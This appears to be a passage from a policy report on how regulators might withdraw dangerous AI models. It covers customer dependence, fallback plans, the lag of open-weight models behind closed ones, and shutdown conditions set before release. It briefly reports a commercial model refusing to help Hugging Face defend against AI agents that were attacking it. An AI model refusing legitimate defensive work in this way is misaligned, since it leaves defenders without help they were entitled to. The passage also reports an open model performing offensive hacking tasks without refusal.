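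Businesses depend on models differently because they build software and working routines around them. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) described the shutdown as a warning to companies without a plan for losing a model. But Fable had been available for only three days, so few companies could have relied on it for anything important.

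The Pentagon is a better example of critical dependence. It used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported before the Pentagon's ban that removing Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change how they fed data into models and shared it with intelligence agencies. Nobody seems to have published a count of hospitals, banks or utilities that rely on a single model, so a regulator should ask developers for that count.

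### How dependence protects a dangerous model

Suppose a sudden shutdown of Heron costs each organisation using it $10,000 a day until it has a replacement. In the first month, 40 organisations use Heron and each needs two days to replace it, so a shutdown would cost them $0.8 million in total. By month 12, 400 organisations use it and each needs 30 days, so the total would be $120 million.

If the regulator learns that Heron has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, shutting it down would avoid an expected loss of $50 million. That easily justifies a shutdown in the first month but not in month 12, although the danger is the same. If every customer had a fallback that preserved 80% of Heron's value, the cost of a shutdown in month 12 would fall to $24 million, and it would be worthwhile again.

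O'Brien and colleagues suggest three kinds of fallback for critical services: an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. An earlier model from the same developer was enough in June 2026, because the order left Anthropic's other models available. That fallback would not help if the government barred the whole company, as the Pentagon did. Critical services therefore need a fallback from another supplier or one that doesn't use AI.

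Customers can also make switching easier. Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, drew a lesson from the shutdown about "model abstraction", which means putting a layer of software between a company's programs and the model so that the company can change models without rewriting everything. The company still has to test the replacement, which may answer the same questions differently.

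Notice periods suit harms that build up slowly. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice than its rivals, 60 days' notice may be safer than leaving hospitals without a system overnight. If criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks, the regulator can't wait. It could let a short list of critical customers keep using the model, but only if somebody has drawn up the list in advance.

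Customers should also rehearse a shutdown. A hospital that goes without Heron for one day every three months will find out whether its fallback works and whether its staff still know how to do the job. The developer should hold drills too, and name someone who can order the shutdown if the chief executive is unavailable.

Sudden withdrawals also encourage customers to choose models that nobody can withdraw. AISI lists the reliability of such models among the benefits of open weights. Hugging Face chose an open-weight model for a more urgent reason. When AI agents attacked it in 2026, it turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

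### How far behind are the open models?

Withdrawing a model achieves less if people can soon download one just as good. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on an index of general ability 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

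Based on Raschka's figures, a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have kept its level of general ability from the public for at most five months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and by 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. The delay would have been shorter if another closed model had matched Fable 5 before then.

The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open model in that comparison, scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Some scores came from only a few tests, and the estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

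AISI's results from the summer were less reassuring, with a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so comparing their estimates doesn't show whether the lag has grown since the summer.

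### Does withdrawal buy anything?

On one reading, withdrawal achieves very little. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had caught up and that organisations should prepare for attackers to have the same abilities. Open models also have weaker protections. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Users who lost one closed model could also move to another, since in October five models from three companies were within three points of each other on Epoch AI's general index.

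On the other reading, withdrawal protects the defenders' head start. If defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and repair 1,500 a month, they could fix 4,500 during a three-month lead and 9,000 during a six-month one.

The repairs also have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An open model can therefore exploit the delay between writing a fix and delivering it, even if it couldn't have found the flaw itself.

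For hacking, the second reading is more convincing as long as defenders keep their access. A full shutdown uses up part of the lead it is meant to protect. Defenders using Mythos lost two weeks in June, about 7% of a lead of six and a half months. A regulator should therefore prefer to withdraw a model from the public but let vetted defenders keep it, unless it is dangerous in their hands too.

Delaying misuse by withdrawing a model helps less when nobody can use the time to prepare. If a model helps people design a pathogen and no vaccine is likely for years, a three-month delay mainly means three fewer months of danger. That may still justify a withdrawal, since one attack could kill many people, but the regulator shouldn't expect the world to be much safer when the delay ends.

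### What has to be settled before release

The regulator can tighten most of Heron's limits after release, but some conditions have to be in place before the first customer gets access:

1. **Weights.** Northfield protects them from theft and does not publish them without a separate decision, which must follow a period of hosted use.
2. **Cloud companies.** Each one agrees to cut off access within an hour if Northfield or the regulator orders it, and to delete its copy of the weights on request.
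3. **Installed copies.** Each copy stops unless it receives a new key every week, and the customer accepts inspections.
4. **Records.** Northfield identifies its users and logs their requests from the first day, because it can't later reconstruct who received which answers.
5. **Contracts.** Customers agree not to train other models on Heron's answers and accept that an emergency shutdown may come without notice.
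6. **Fallbacks.** Critical services show that they can work without Heron before they start using it.

The regulator could add the last two later, but customers would then have less reason to agree and more to lose. It could not impose the first on copies that strangers had already downloaded.

These conditions would also prevent some legitimate uses. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server may need a model installed on its own computers, and some safety researchers need the weights. The regulator could let them use less capable models under fewer of these conditions, if it is willing to leave those models in use permanently.
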